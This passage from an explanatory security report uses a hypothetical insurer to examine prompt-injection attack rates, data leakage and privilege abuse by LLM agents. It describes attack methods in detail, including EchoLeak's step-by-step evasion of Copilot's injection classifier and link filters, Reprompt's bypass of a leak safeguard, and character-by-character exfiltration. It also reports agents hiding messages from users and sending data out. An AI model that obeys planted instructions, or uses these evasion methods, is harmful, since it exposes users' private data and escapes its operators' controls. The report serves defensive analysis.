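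Nasr and colleagues also ran a contest with more than 500 human participants. On a subset of scenarios, the participants collectively succeeded every time, while the search program succeeded 69 percent of the time. Although this compares a crowd with a single program, it suggests that automated tests miss weaknesses that people can find.

### Public competitions

*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes a competition in which almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts to attack 22 models and caused more than 62,000 policy violations. Attempts to make an agent breach confidentiality succeeded 29.8 percent of the time on average when the attack came through third-party material, and 7.8 percent when it came through the user's own message. In a test on a subset of the attacks, ten queries were enough to produce nearly all the targeted violations on most models.

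*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a later competition, devoted to indirect injection, in which 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts on 13 models. Each participant controlled one piece of outside material, such as an email or a code comment. The attack had to make the agent perform a specified harmful action and, in nearly all scenarios, leave no sign of it in its reply to the user. In one scenario, a planted email got an assistant to mark a message about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary.

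Attacks succeeded against all 13 models, at rates from 0.5 percent for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5 percent for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Participants succeeded against Opus 4.5 in 13 of 37 scenarios and against Gemini 2.5 Pro in all 37. For every model, successes grew roughly in proportion to attempts, so participants showed no sign of running out of attacks.

Dziemian and colleagues then replayed 2,679 successful attacks on every model. The 44 that had worked on Opus 4.5 succeeded on the other models between 44 and 81 percent of the time, while none of those that had worked on Qwen3 VL, one of the weaker models, succeeded on Opus 4.5. One template, which presented the situation as a simulation with a fake control panel, worked in 21 scenarios and on nine models with small changes. An attack that works on a strong model may therefore work on many others.

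These participants knew more than most real attackers would, because they could read the conversation up to the point of attack and knew exactly which tool call they had to cause. Dziemian and colleagues therefore treat their rates as an upper bound for single-turn attacks. An attacker who could adapt over several turns might do better. Gray Swan, the security company that hosted the competition, has continued it, and *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) lists rounds up to August 2026 and a three-week bounty for attacks on production agents.

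### The objection that training has made attacks rare

The newest models resist far more attacks than those of 2024 or 2025, so a company might reasonably ask whether the remaining risk matters. The best evidence that it may not is in the system card for Claude Opus 5, the test report Anthropic published with the model in July 2026. The table shows the share of attempts that succeeded when the models reasoned before acting. The last column shows the results with Anthropic's safeguards added.

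| Setting | Opus 4.8 | Mythos 5 | Opus 5 | Opus 5 with safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding: 40 scenarios, 200 attempts each | 7.03% | 0.45% | 0.56% | 0.18% |
| Computer use: 14 scenarios, 200 attempts each | 7.14% | 0.82% | 0.54% | 0.25% |
| Browser: 129 scenarios, 10 attempts each | 31.5% | 29.7% | 3.70% | 0% |

Other developers have made progress too. OpenAI describes GPT-6 Astra as significantly more robust to injection than GPT-5.6 Sol. It also reported that GPT-6 Sol scored 99.99 percent against direct injection and 97.13 percent against indirect injection, according to Cross (2026), in *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense*. In an independent tracker that Gray Swan launched in December 2026, Google's Gemini 4 Argon was compromised within 15 attacks 2.3 percent of the time and Gemini 4 Carbon 2.5 percent of the time, as iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds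 Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reported.

Attacks on the best models now usually fail, so the objection holds for them, but not for every model a company might choose. On the same tracker, Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL had a rate of 94.3 percent, and Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* gives 64.7 percent for Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro. Companies can run open models like Nemotron on their own machines, which may appeal to an insurer with confidential files.

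Resistance in one setting also does not carry over to another. Mythos 5 was slightly more robust than Opus 5 in coding but about eight times as vulnerable in a browser. An earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, resisted every attack in a coding test, but VentureBeat reported that a single attempt succeeded 17.8 percent of the time when the model operated a graphical interface. Harrow would need a test result for an agent that reads email and issues refunds.

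Opus 5 achieved the impressive result of zero failures in the browser test with help from Anthropic's auto mode, which screens what the agent reads and uses a classifier to block dangerous tool calls. Without auto mode, Opus 5 failed in 11 of the 129 scenarios. The true failure rate with auto mode could still be above zero. If the 129 scenarios were a random sample of those an agent might meet, a true failure rate of 2.3 percent would still produce no failures about one time in twenty.

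A new attacker can also find what a test missed. *The safety number that was zero until someone tried* (Heaton, 2026) reports that an outside firm measured an attack success rate of 0.00 percent over 72 scenarios against auto mode in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, and that the researcher Johann Rehberger later reached roughly 60 to 80 percent on a small sample. PromptArmor's *FrontierBreach* claims successful attacks on frontier models from every provider, including Gemini 4 Carbon, though PromptArmor is a security company with an interest in such results.

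### Percentages that cannot be compared

Attack success rates look alike even when they measure different things. Claude Opus 4.5 has at least five such rates, three from Dziemian and colleagues and two from an earlier Gray Swan benchmark covered in The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*.

| Figure for Opus 4.5 | What it counts |
|---|---|
| 0.5% | all attempts by competition participants, including their failed drafts |
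| 2.5% | replays of attacks that had already worked on at least one model |
| 4.7% | single attempts with very strong attacks |
| 35% | scenarios in which any participant ever succeeded |
| 63% | cases in which at least one of 100 very strong attacks succeeded |

A supplier could truthfully quote any of these figures, so comparing one supplier's 0.5 percent with another's 63 percent would not show which model is safer.

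Less obvious differences in testing can also make comparisons between models unreliable. Anthropic's Opus 5 system card also reports results on a benchmark built from Gray Swan's competition. Within 15 attempts, attackers succeeded against Opus 5 in 2.0 percent of cases, against Meta's Muse Spark in 16.5 percent and against GPT-5.6 Sol in 20.0 percent. Anthropic tested its own models without extra safeguards but tested the others through their public services, which may have had extra safeguards. It also cautions against comparing Gemini 3.1 Pro with the rest, because participants had developed the attacks partly against that model. Nor do the results show that Opus 5 resists attacks better than Gemini 4 Argon, whose 2.3 percent comes from a later test that may have used different attacks.

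Results differ even more between studies that assume different attackers. *ECLIPSE* (Zhao, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports success rates of up to 96.7 percent, but its attacker is the agent's own user and can also rewrite the descriptions of the agent's tools, whereas a customer who emails Harrow has neither kind of access.

### What repeated attempts do to a small percentage

An attacker who fails can usually try again. If each attempt succeeds with probability p and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is:

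P(at least one success) = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

At the competition's attack success rate for Opus 4.5 (p = 0.005), the chance of at least one success in 100 independent attempts is 1 − 0.995¹⁰⁰, or about 39 percent. The chance passes 50 percent on the 139th attempt and reaches 99 percent after a thousand.

The formula assumes that every attempt has the same chance of success, independent of the others. When real attempts don't fit this assumption, the attacker's chance of success can be lower than the formula gives. Suppose that nine out of ten of Harrow's procedures cannot be attacked, and that attempts on the tenth succeed 5 percent of the time. The average is still 0.5 percent. But an attacker who picks a procedure at random and makes 100 attempts on it has only about a 10 percent chance of success, and more attempts on the same procedure barely raise it.

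Anthropic's results show this kind of clustering. In the computer-use test without safeguards, 0.54 percent of attempts on Opus 5 succeeded. If the 200 attempts per scenario were independent, at least one should have succeeded in about nine of the 14 scenarios, but all of the roughly 15 successes were in a single scenario. In coding, independent attempts should have produced at least one success in 27 of 40 scenarios, but did so in 13. The earlier benchmark for Opus 4.5 shows the same pattern. Single attempts succeeded 4.7 percent of the time, so the chance of at least one success in 100 independent attempts should have been 99 percent, but the measured rate was 63 percent.

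An attacker who learns from earlier attempts can succeed far more often than one whose attempts are independent. In Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian's experiment with forged authorisations, unrevised emails succeeded 0.67 percent of the time. At that rate, 15 independent attempts would have produced a success in about 10 percent of scenarios. The attacking model reached 96.7 percent by revising its emails after each result. Attackers can also reuse attacks that worked. When Dziemian and colleagues reran successful attacks on the same Claude and GPT models, at least half worked again, so a second success can be far easier than the first.

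How much an attacker can learn depends partly on the agent. Anthropic points out that outsiders rarely know the details of the system they are attacking, and that repeated attempts make detection more likely. David C therefore recommends logging failed tool calls, which may reveal an attacker who is still refining a text. However, Harrow's support agent answers every email, and the sender can learn something about how it works from each answer. An attacker can also rent the same commercial model, build a rough copy of the agent and practise on that. Harrow's logs would then contain only the final email, not the practice attempts.

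## Data leakage: information reaching people who should not have it

Data leakage occurs when information reaches someone who is not entitled to it. It is called exfiltration when an attacker causes it deliberately, but a careless employee or a badly set permission can also cause a leak. To describe a leak, an investigator has to identify the source of the information, the path it took, who received it, and the rule that should have prevented them from receiving it.

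Harrow's support agent sent a medical report to the wrong customer because two customers had the same surname. The source was the claims archive, the path was the agent's reply, and the recipient was the other customer. This broke the rule that policyholders may see only their own files. If the agent had sent an invented diagnosis instead, that would have been a malfunction but not a leak, because nothing about the real patient would have left the archive.

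Permission is what the access software allows, while entitlement is what the company's rules, its contracts and the law allow. Ideally the two match, but the software can enforce only the permissions someone has set.

Leaks from deployed systems take three main routes:

| Route | Source | Path | Recipient | Rule broken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An employee uses an outside AI service | files the employee may read | the employee pastes the text | the service's provider | the company never agreed to share the data with this provider |
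| An assistant finds a file with loose permissions | a shared folder | search software and the assistant's answer | a colleague | the colleague's job gives no right to the contents |
| An attacker plants instructions | anything the agent can reach | a link, image, tool call or message | the attacker | outsiders have no right to the data |

A model can also repeat personal details it memorised in training, but those were in its weights before the company connected it to anything.

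### Pasting company data into outside services

A claims handler at Harrow has forty medical reports to summarise before the weekend. She pastes them into a free chatbot through her personal account and gets accurate summaries back. The data leaks as soon as the first report reaches the chatbot's provider, because Harrow never agreed to share it with them.

A provider that deletes the text within an hour does less harm than one that keeps it, shows it to contractors or trains a model on it. But in every case the information has reached a recipient with no right to it, even if the chatbot never answers.

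Harrow's own staff assistant may run on a model from the same provider. If Harrow's contract lets the provider process claims data for this purpose, pasting the same report into the staff assistant is not a leak. The text and even the model may be identical in both cases, so an investigator has to read the contract to tell them apart. Permissions on the claims archive would not have prevented the leak, because the handler was entitled to open every report she pasted.

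Harrow could ban outside services, but the handler would still have forty reports to summarise. An approved assistant that does the job well would give her less reason to break the ban.

### Files that staff can open but should not see

Suppose in 2019 someone in Harrow's personnel department saved a salary spreadsheet in a folder that all staff can open. Nobody outside the department knew the spreadsheet was there. Harrow then connects its staff assistant to the shared drive. A clerk asks what team leaders usually earn, the search software finds the spreadsheet, and the assistant answers with names and figures.

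This is a leak because the clerk was not entitled to see his colleagues' salaries, even though his account had permission to open the spreadsheet. He could have opened it on any day since 2019 if he had known where to look. The assistant made it easy to find, and he may not have wanted to see individual salaries.

Assistants of this kind search many sources. According to *Breaking down 'EchoLeak', the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability* (Ravia, 2025), Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant in Microsoft's office programs, searches the user's mailbox, stored files, internal websites and Teams chat history. If permissions are wrong in any of these places, the assistant can include material in an answer that the user should not see. Switching off the assistant would make Harrow's spreadsheet hard to find again, but the file would remain exposed until someone corrected the folder's permissions.

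### The Copilot fault with confidential emails

A company can also use labels to keep material out of an assistant. A sensitivity label can mark an email as confidential, and a data loss prevention policy sets what software may do with labelled material. In early 2026 these controls failed in Microsoft 365 Copilot Chat, with no attacker involved. Windows Central quoted a Microsoft service alert which said that Copilot was summarising emails labelled confidential even where a company had configured a data loss prevention policy.

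According to the technology news site The Stack, Microsoft logged the fault on 3 February, found an error in its code, and began deploying a fix within three hours. A week later it said the problem had begun on 21 January. It was still monitoring the fix on 19 February.

Microsoft told The Stack that Copilot Chat could return content from confidential emails in users' own Drafts and Sent Items folders that they had written themselves. It said that nobody had gained access to information "they weren't already authorized to see". Microsoft maintained that its access controls and data protection policies had remained intact, but acknowledged that Copilot had not excluded protected content as it was designed to.

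If that account is complete, the fault was a malfunction rather than a leak to another person, because users were reading their own emails. A company that had barred Copilot from its confidential mail might still object that the Copilot service itself was not authorized to receive it. Microsoft already stores the same emails for its customers, so whether the objection holds depends on whether the contract and the company's policy treat storage and AI processing as separate purposes.

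A user might also have copied a summary into a message to someone else without realising it came from a confidential email, which would clearly be a leak. Microsoft did not answer when The Stack asked whether sensitive information had crossed boundaries inside organisations or left them.

### Three conditions for theft by planted instructions

An attacker who wants to steal data by prompt injection has to get instructions to the agent, have it reach the data, and collect the result. In June 2025, Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, listed three conditions that together expose an agent to this kind of theft:

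- It has access to private data.
- It reads untrusted content.
- It can communicate with the outside in a way that could carry data.

An attacker can steal data through planted instructions only if the agent has private data worth stealing, reads text from people its owner doesn't trust, and can send data out of the session. Removing any one of these conditions prevents the theft even if the model obeys every planted instruction. This is a great advantage because nobody can guarantee that a model will resist such instructions.

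The three conditions make theft possible, but the injection still has to work. Most attempts fail against the best models of 2026, so Willison's statement that an attacker could "easily" trick an agent that meets all three conditions is too strong for those models.

Harrow's support agent meets all three conditions. It reads claims files, accepts emails from anyone and sends replies. The service depends on the emails and replies, but Harrow can limit which files the agent reads. If the harness checks who sent an email and lets the agent open only that customer's file, an attacker who writes in under his own name can get only his own data.

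Companies can meet the conditions without noticing, because the tools may come from different suppliers. Sometimes a single connector meets them all, as in Willison's example of a connector to GitHub, a site where programmers store and discuss code. The connector could read public bug reports, which anyone can write. It could also open private code and publish proposed changes that contained what it had found.

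Breaking this path does not prevent other harm. Planted text could still make an agent delete records or pay a false refund, and the surname mix-up at Harrow required no untrusted content.

### Ways out

The third condition is hard to check because many ordinary functions can carry data. A link can hold information in its web address, which the site's server records when someone clicks. *Trust No AI* (2024) describes such a flaw, which a researcher found in Microsoft 365 Copilot in February 2024. A phishing email made Copilot search the user's inbox and put what it found into a link, in characters that the user couldn't see. Microsoft fixed the flaw that July. Amazon stopped displaying links in its business assistant, Amazon Q, to deal with a similar weakness.

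An image's address can also carry data, and the user doesn't have to click anything, because the browser requests the image as soon as it displays the answer.

Tool calls can send data without displaying anything. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) describes ShadowLeak, an attack on ChatGPT's Deep Research agent that worked when a user had connected the agent to Gmail. Hidden instructions in an email made the agent look for sensitive data in the inbox and visit a web address that contained the data. The request came from the service's own servers, so the user's browser and the employer's monitoring software might have recorded nothing. Researchers reported the flaw in June 2025, and a fix followed in early August.

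The most obvious way for data to leak is through messages, including email replies, calendar invitations and comments on shared documents. Harrow's agent can leak a file without a trick involving an image, since its job is to write to people outside the company.

Data can leak even through a channel that carries one character at a time. The Hacker News described a variant of ShadowLeak called ZombieAgent, in which the attacker supplies 37 web addresses, one for each letter and digit and one for a space. The agent leaks the data by visiting the address for each character in turn, so it never has to build an address that contains the secret. Each visit conveys about 5.2 bits (log₂ 37), and an eight-digit policy number takes eight visits.

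### EchoLeak, step by step

In January 2025, Ravia's team at the company Aim Security built an attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot that required no click from the victim. They called it EchoLeak, and the public catalogue of software flaws lists it as CVE-2025-32711. Reddy and Gujral (2025), in *EchoLeak*, describe an attacker who has no account at the company and cannot put questions to Copilot, but can email an employee who uses Copilot for ordinary work. The attack worked as follows:

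1. The researchers sent a long email with sections on common staff topics, such as onboarding and leave of absence, and repeated their instructions in each section. They assumed that Copilot's search software split long texts into passages, so that a question on any of these topics could retrieve one of them.
2. Microsoft used a classifier to catch planted instructions. The researchers worded theirs as requests to the human recipient and never mentioned AI, so the classifier let the email through.
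3. When the employee asked Copilot about one of these topics, the search software put the email into the context. The model followed its instructions, picked out the most sensitive information in the context and added it to a web address on the attacker's server.
4. Copilot removed outside links from its answers, but its filter recognised only the usual format. The researchers had the model use a less common one, in which the address appears on a separate line.
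5. A link would still have needed a click. The researchers therefore used the same format for an image, which the browser tried to load automatically.
6. The browser accepted images only from approved sites, and the attacker's server was not among them. However, the list included a Microsoft Teams service that would fetch any address it received. The researchers sent the request through that service, which delivered the data to their server.

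They also asked the "recipient" not to mention the email, citing compliance, so Copilot did not name it as a source. Reddy and Gujral note that the employee would have seen nothing more suspicious than a broken image.

According to Ravia, the attack could take anything in the model's context: the chat history, the documents and messages Copilot had fetched, and details such as the user's name. The context held only part of what the employee could open, but the attacker got another chance each time a new question retrieved the email. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* reports that Microsoft rated the severity at 9.3 out of 10 and the US National Vulnerability Database rated it at 7.5.

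Researchers demonstrated EchoLeak and reported it privately, and there is no sign that anyone used it against a customer. Ravia wrote that Microsoft had confirmed that no customers were affected, and GCVE's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025) includes an assessment by the US cybersecurity agency CISA that lists exploitation as "none". Reddy and Gujral call EchoLeak the first known case in which someone had "weaponized" prompt injection to steal data from a production system, which makes it sound like a theft. It was also not the first attack to get data out of Microsoft 365 Copilot, since the 2024 flaw had already allowed that with a click. Ravia makes the narrower and better supported claim that EchoLeak was the first such attack on a widely used AI product that did not depend on anything specific the user did.

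Microsoft deployed a fix on its own servers in May 2025, a month before the flaw became public, so customers had nothing to install. Reddy and Gujral describe changes that strip the less common link format and embedded images from outside content. Willison had noticed that suppliers usually respond this way, by closing the route through which data left. This stops the specific attack, but the model may still follow instructions from an outsider's email.

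The same research team, now part of Cato Networks, showed in December 2026 that this had happened again. Infosecurity Magazine's *Three Zero-Click Vulnerabilities Discovered in Microsoft 365 Copilot* (2026) reports that they found three new attacks, together called ReLeak, each of which began with an email and got past Microsoft's classifier. Each used a different way out:

- Copilot put the data into an image address, and Microsoft's search engine Bing fetched it.
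- Copilot created a document with the data in a link, which Microsoft's background software then opened.
- Copilot ran program code that sent the data directly to an outside server, although Microsoft had meant to cut that code off from the network.

The document route could work even after the chat had ended, according to Punto Informatico's *ReLeak*. Cato reported the flaws between 29 July and 20 August, and Microsoft patched them between 17 September and 15 November. Cato knew of no affected customers, but complained that Microsoft had made too little progress since EchoLeak. Cato sells security products, but three working attacks on the same assistant are good evidence for its complaint.

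### Reprompt and SearchLeak

In January 2026 the security company Varonis published *Reprompt*, which describes an attack on Copilot Personal, Microsoft's consumer assistant. A link to Copilot's real website could contain a prompt, which Copilot ran as if the user had typed it. After one click, Copilot began sending personal details to the attacker's server, and the server replied with further instructions. Copilot had a safeguard against such leaks, but it checked only the first request, so the researchers told Copilot to do everything twice. The attack continued even if the user closed the chat.

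Microsoft patched the flaw. It did not affect Microsoft 365 Copilot, the version companies use, so Reprompt is not an example of a leak from an enterprise assistant.

Five months later, Varonis found a similar weakness in the company version, Microsoft 365 Copilot. Varonis' *SearchLeak* (2026) describes a one-click attack on its enterprise search that could steal emails, meeting details, private files and login codes. Microsoft's *M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2026) lists the flaw as fully mitigated and not exploited.

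### Silent Egress

EchoLeak showed that an attack could work against a real product, but not how often. *Silent Egress* (Lan, Kaul and colleagues, 2026) measured success rates in a simulated system. The agent ran on Qwen2.5 7B, a small open model, and had a tool for making web requests and a secret in its context.

In every run, the user asked the agent to summarise a web page. The harness fetched the page and added its text, including parts that visitors don't normally see, to the agent's context. The researchers planted instructions in one of four places: the title, the page description, the body or the text of a link. The instructions were to send the secret either whole or in four pieces. The agent reached the page directly or through redirects. The researchers ran each of the 16 combinations 30 times.

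The agent contacted the attacker's server in 423 of the 480 runs, or 88.1 percent. It never did so in 120 runs with harmless pages. It made contact in 238 of 240 runs when instructed to send the whole secret, and in 185 of 240 when instructed to send it in pieces. These figures count any request to the attacker's server, so they don't show how often the attacker could have put the pieces back together.

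In 95 percent of the successful attacks, the agent's final answer to the user looked harmless. Someone who checked only the answers would have missed nearly all the leaks, because the data left through tool calls.

Lan and colleagues then tried several defences, using the whole secret and instructions in the body of the page, with 30 runs for each:

| Defence | Agent tried to send data | Request reached the attacker |
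|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% |
| Warning in the developer's instructions | 66.7% | 66.7% |
| Tags around the web page's text | 100% | 100% |
| Warning and tags | 56.7% | 56.7% |
| List of approved sites | 100% | 0% |
| Block on suspicious web addresses | 83.3% | 0% |
| Block on words such as "password" in addresses | 23.3% | 0% |
| Block on random-looking strings in addresses | 0% | 0% |

The list of approved sites gave the clearest result. The agent tried to send the secret in every run, and ordinary code blocked it every time. But Lan and colleagues deliberately chose an attacker's site that was obviously not on the list. EchoLeak got past a similar list by going through an approved Microsoft service, and Lan and colleagues acknowledge that real attackers could use compromised sites or redirects in the same way.

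The last row is harder to believe. The filter blocks long strings with high entropy, a measure of how varied their characters are:

H = −Σ p(c) log₂ p(c)

Here p(c) is the share of the string's characters that are c. The filter blocks values longer than ten characters if H exceeds 4.0. Yet the agent never tried to send the secret in those runs. Lan and colleagues suggest that the model avoids random-looking strings when the filter is active, but they don't explain how a check outside the model could influence it. The 20-character sample key in their paper has an entropy of only about 3.85, so the filter would let it through. It would also let through any four-character piece of a key, because it ignores short strings.

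The 88.1 percent figure should not be taken as an estimate for commercial agents. Lan and colleagues call it a lower bound because they used simple attacks, but they also say their setup favoured the attacker. They placed the secret directly in the context, gave the model almost no other instructions and tested only one small model. They suggest that stronger models might be more vulnerable because they follow instructions better, but the low attack success rates of models such as Claude Opus 5 suggest the opposite. The finding most likely to apply to commercial agents is that users can learn little from a harmless answer about what an agent has sent elsewhere.

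### A conclusion drawn from permitted facts

People can sometimes learn confidential information that isn't in any document they opened. Suppose a manager at Harrow is allowed to see total medical claims for groups of staff, but not claims for individuals. Last year's total for her department of nine was £41,200. A second report for the same period leaves out the one person who has since resigned, and its total is £29,700. When the manager asks the assistant to explain the difference, it replies that the former colleague claimed £11,500.

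This is a leak because she was entitled to both totals but not to the difference between them. The assistant only did a subtraction she could have done herself, and Harrow had in effect given her the figure when it gave her both reports. Checking permissions on each document would not catch this, because the leak comes from combining them. Harrow would have to stop issuing totals for groups that differ by one person.

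It is harder to say whether an uncertain inference is a leak. The assistant might look at a colleague's calendar and suggest to a manager that the colleague may be seriously ill. A wrong guess may be hurtful and unfair without revealing a fact about the colleague's health, but a well-founded one gives the manager some information, because it makes her more confident of something she has no right to know. The definition does not specify the degree of confidence at which this becomes a leak. Harrow could avoid the question by forbidding the assistant to speculate about colleagues' health.

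### A correct answer to someone with mistaken access

Suppose an administrator means to add Anna Reed in personnel to the group that can read disciplinary files, but adds Anna Reid in marketing instead. When Reid asks the company's AI assistant about a colleague, it summarises the colleague's written warning. The search software followed the permissions the administrator had set, and the assistant's summary was accurate.

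It is still a leak, because Reid's job gives her no right to the file. Software permissions do not make a disclosure proper, because a company can set them incorrectly. The administrator's error caused this leak, so retraining the model would not prevent a repeat.

The same distinction applies to Microsoft's assurance about the confidential emails, because "authorized" can mean that the software allowed access or that the person had a right to the information. For emails that users wrote themselves, both are nearly always true. The same assurance about a shared drive would be much less reassuring, because it could be true of both Reid and the clerk who found the salary spreadsheet.

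Investigators need something other than the access settings, such as a job description or a written policy, to establish who was entitled to see the information. If Harrow has never decided who may see disciplinary files, investigators may be unable to tell whether a leak occurred.

### Data kept in logs

Harrow's harness logs everything the model receives and every tool call it makes. The log helps investigators reconstruct an attack, but it also contains a copy of any medical report the agent has read, and its permissions may differ from those of the claims archive.

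Storing the reports in the log is not a leak if only people entitled to read them can open it. If software engineers can open the log too, Harrow has exposed the reports, but they have not leaked until an engineer who isn't entitled to read them reads one. Harrow may not be able to prove that this hasn't happened, particularly if it keeps no record of who opens the log. It would then be sensible to investigate as though a leak had happened.

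If an outside company stores the log, it receives the reports as soon as the harness sends them, which is a leak unless its contract with Harrow allows it to hold medical data. The question of a leak can also arise later, when a customer's claim passes its deletion date. Harrow may delete the file from the archive but forget the copy in the log, where people who once had a right to read it still can.

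## Privilege abuse: an agent's access used for the wrong purpose

Privilege abuse is the use of an agent's identity, credentials or permissions for a purpose its principal did not authorise. The principal is the person or organisation on whose authority the agent acts. At Harrow, that is usually the company or an employee who has lent the agent their own access. Privilege abuse can occur even when the account is valid and every permission check passes. Security researchers described one form of it, the confused deputy problem, decades before companies deployed language-model agents.

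### The compiler that overwrote the billing file

In *The Confused Deputy*, Hardy (1988) told a "nearly true" story about Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Its customers could run a compiler, a program that translates source code into a form the machine can execute. They could also name a file for the compiler to write debugging information to.

Tymshare wanted statistics on how customers used the programming language, so its engineers had the compiler record them in a file in a directory called SYSX. To allow this, they gave the compiler a licence to write to any file in SYSX, which also held the company's billing records. A customer learned the name of the billing file and gave it to the compiler as the place for his debugging output. Because the compiler had a licence for SYSX, the operating system let it write to the file, and Tymshare lost its billing records.

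Hardy considered the obvious repairs and rejected them. The compiler could not refuse to write outside the customer's directory, because customers had good reasons to send output elsewhere. It could not refuse every file in SYSX either, because someone with proper access might want output there. A check for the name of the billing file would have left the other sensitive files unprotected. The code that wrote the debugging output had been correct until the engineers granted the licence.

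Hardy traced the problem to the compiler's two sources of authority. The customer who ran it lent it the right to write to his files, and the licence gave it the right to write in SYSX. When the compiler opened a file, it could not specify which right it was using, so the operating system accepted either. Hardy used the term "confused deputy" for such a program, which a less privileged party induces to misuse its legitimate authority.

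Tymshare's engineers first added a command that let a program declare which authority it was using. A request to open the billing file using the customer's authority would then fail, as it should. But some programs needed more than two kinds of authority, and some kinds did not involve files.

Hardy came to prefer capabilities, which are references that identify a file and also carry permission to use it. The customer would give the compiler a capability for the output file instead of a name. A customer with no right to the billing file would have no capability to give. GNU's *confused deputy* traces the problem to separating designation from authorization, which a capability combines.

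### The same parts in an agent

Each part of Hardy's story has a counterpart in Harrow's support agent:

| At Tymshare | At Harrow |
|---|---|
| The compiler | The support agent |
| The customer who runs it | A person who emails the agent |
| The licence to write in SYSX | The service account, which can open every policyholder's file |
| The billing file | Another policyholder's file |
| The file name the customer supplied | A policy number in the email |
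| The operating system's check on the compiler | The claims archive's check on the service account |

A confused deputy doesn't require prompt injection. Suppose a man emails Harrow, gives his neighbour's policy number and asks how the claim is going. The archive returns the neighbour's file because the request comes from an account that may open any file. If the agent replies with the details, the man has used Harrow's authority to read something he could not have opened himself.

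Prompt injection gives an attacker more control than the Tymshare customer had. The customer could choose only a file name, and the compiler's code fixed everything else. Someone who successfully plants instructions in an email may also influence which tools the agent uses, in what order, and what it does with the results.

### Passing authority along with the request

Harrow can apply Hardy's remedy to the case of the man with the neighbour's policy number. The harness would give the agent a reference only to the sender's own file, so the agent could not use the policy number in the message to open any other file.

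This becomes harder when the model decides what the request involves. The compiler wrote files at fixed points in its code, so a programmer could check whether each one wrote statistics or a customer's output and attach the matching capability. An agent has no such fixed points. If a claims handler asks it to "sort out the storm claims on Mill Lane", the model works out which files to open, whether a surveyor's report matters and whether anyone is due a payment. Someone has to grant authority before the model has done this. If they grant too little, the agent stops halfway, and if they grant much more than the task needs, Harrow has given its agent excess authority, as Tymshare did with its compiler.

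The harness could instead grant access one call at a time. It would then need to determine whether each call follows from the handler's request or from a sentence in somebody's email. A second model could do this, but it too would have to infer the source from text.

An agent also tends to hold several kinds of authority at once. When Harrow's agent handles the doubled premium, it uses the customer's right to see her own file and the company's right to pay refunds. In Hardy's design, the compiler's code would present the right capability for each write, whereas an agent's choice of capability depends on a model that reads the company's rules and the customer's words in one sequence of tokens. Capabilities would still limit the agent to the authority it has been given, but they could not ensure that it used each capability for the right party.

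### Four problems that need different repairs

People use the words "privilege abuse" for several problems, and a company needs to know which of them it has.

The plainest form of privilege abuse is the misuse of properly granted access. Harrow's agent can pay refunds of up to £200 because its job requires it. If a planted email leads the agent to pay £150 to someone who is owed no refund, the payment is a misuse of that access even though Harrow set the permissions correctly.

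In escalation, someone ends up with rights that nobody granted them. For example, a clerk might trick an IT agent that can reset passwords into resetting an administrator's password and telling him the new one. This is abuse by the agent, which used only a right it already had, but it is also escalation by the clerk, who gained the administrator's rights. A report of the incident should specify whose rights increased.

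Excessive agency is a condition, and it can last for years without causing any harm. OWASP, a non-profit foundation whose lists of common weaknesses many security teams use, includes it in the 2025 edition of its list for language model applications. OWASP's *LLM06:2025 Excessive Agency* defines it as the vulnerability that allows damaging actions in response to unexpected, ambiguous or manipulated model output, whatever caused the model to go wrong. OWASP names three root causes:

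- Excessive functionality: a company wants an agent to read documents, but the connector it chooses can also change and delete them.
- Excessive permissions: a tool that should read the current user's documents signs in with an account that can open everyone's.
- Excessive autonomy: a tool deletes a user's documents without asking the user to confirm.

SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications* describes the 2026 entry in the same three terms. Harrow's support agent, which has a service account, closely fits the second example.

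Finally, an attacker can steal an agent's credentials and use them from their own computer. This works even if the agent isn't running, and the quality of its model makes no difference. Using the stolen credentials is privilege abuse under the definition, but it isn't a confused deputy attack, because the agent hasn't been tricked into misusing its access.

OWASP's separate list for agents, published in December 2025, has an entry called "identity and privilege abuse" that covers most of this topic. According to Brownpipe's *Nova classificação de vulnerabilidades expõe riscos de segurança em agentes de IA*, it concerns attackers who exploit trust and delegation between agents to escalate their access and bypass controls. They may do so through inherited roles, cached credentials or old conversation history. TechRepublic's *OWASP Drops First AI Agent Risk List* (2025) instead describes the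 entry as agents unintentionally reusing, escalating or leaking inherited access. *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications*, by Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, who led the work on the list, gives the example of leaked credentials that let agents operate far beyond their intended scope.

An entry this broad is useful as a reminder to check an agent's access, but less useful as a label in an incident report, because it covers problems that need different repairs. Harrow would have to revoke a stolen key, but restrict an account that has too much access. If an email had tricked the agent into misusing a right it needs, neither repair would prevent the next attempt.

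*Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, government guidance that the Australian Signals Directorate and its five partner agencies published in May 2026, uses the term "privilege compromise" for an agent that gains more access than its function needs. One of its examples is a calendar bot that can read everybody's meetings. The bot has what OWASP calls excessive permissions, although "compromise" suggests a break-in.

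### A procurement agent with too much access

The same guidance describes a scenario that combines several of these problems. An organisation uses an agent to approve purchases and write to suppliers. To avoid delays, it gives the agent broad access to financial systems, email and contracts, and reviews those permissions only at the start. Over time, other agents come to accept whatever the procurement agent produces. An attacker then compromises a minor tool in the agent's workflow and uses it to modify contracts and approve payments. No alert goes off, and the logs look normal because a trusted agent carried out every action.

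The organisation created excessive agency months before any attack, by granting the agent more access than its work required. The later false approvals were privilege abuse. The Australian Signals Directorate calls the case a confused deputy, which is accurate for the part where the attacker sends "carefully crafted requests" and the agent carries them out. But the scenario also has the attacker "inherit" the agent's privileges through the compromised tool. If this means that the tool held a copy of the agent's access token, the attacker could have approved the payments himself. That would be credential theft, and better judgement by the agent would not have helped.

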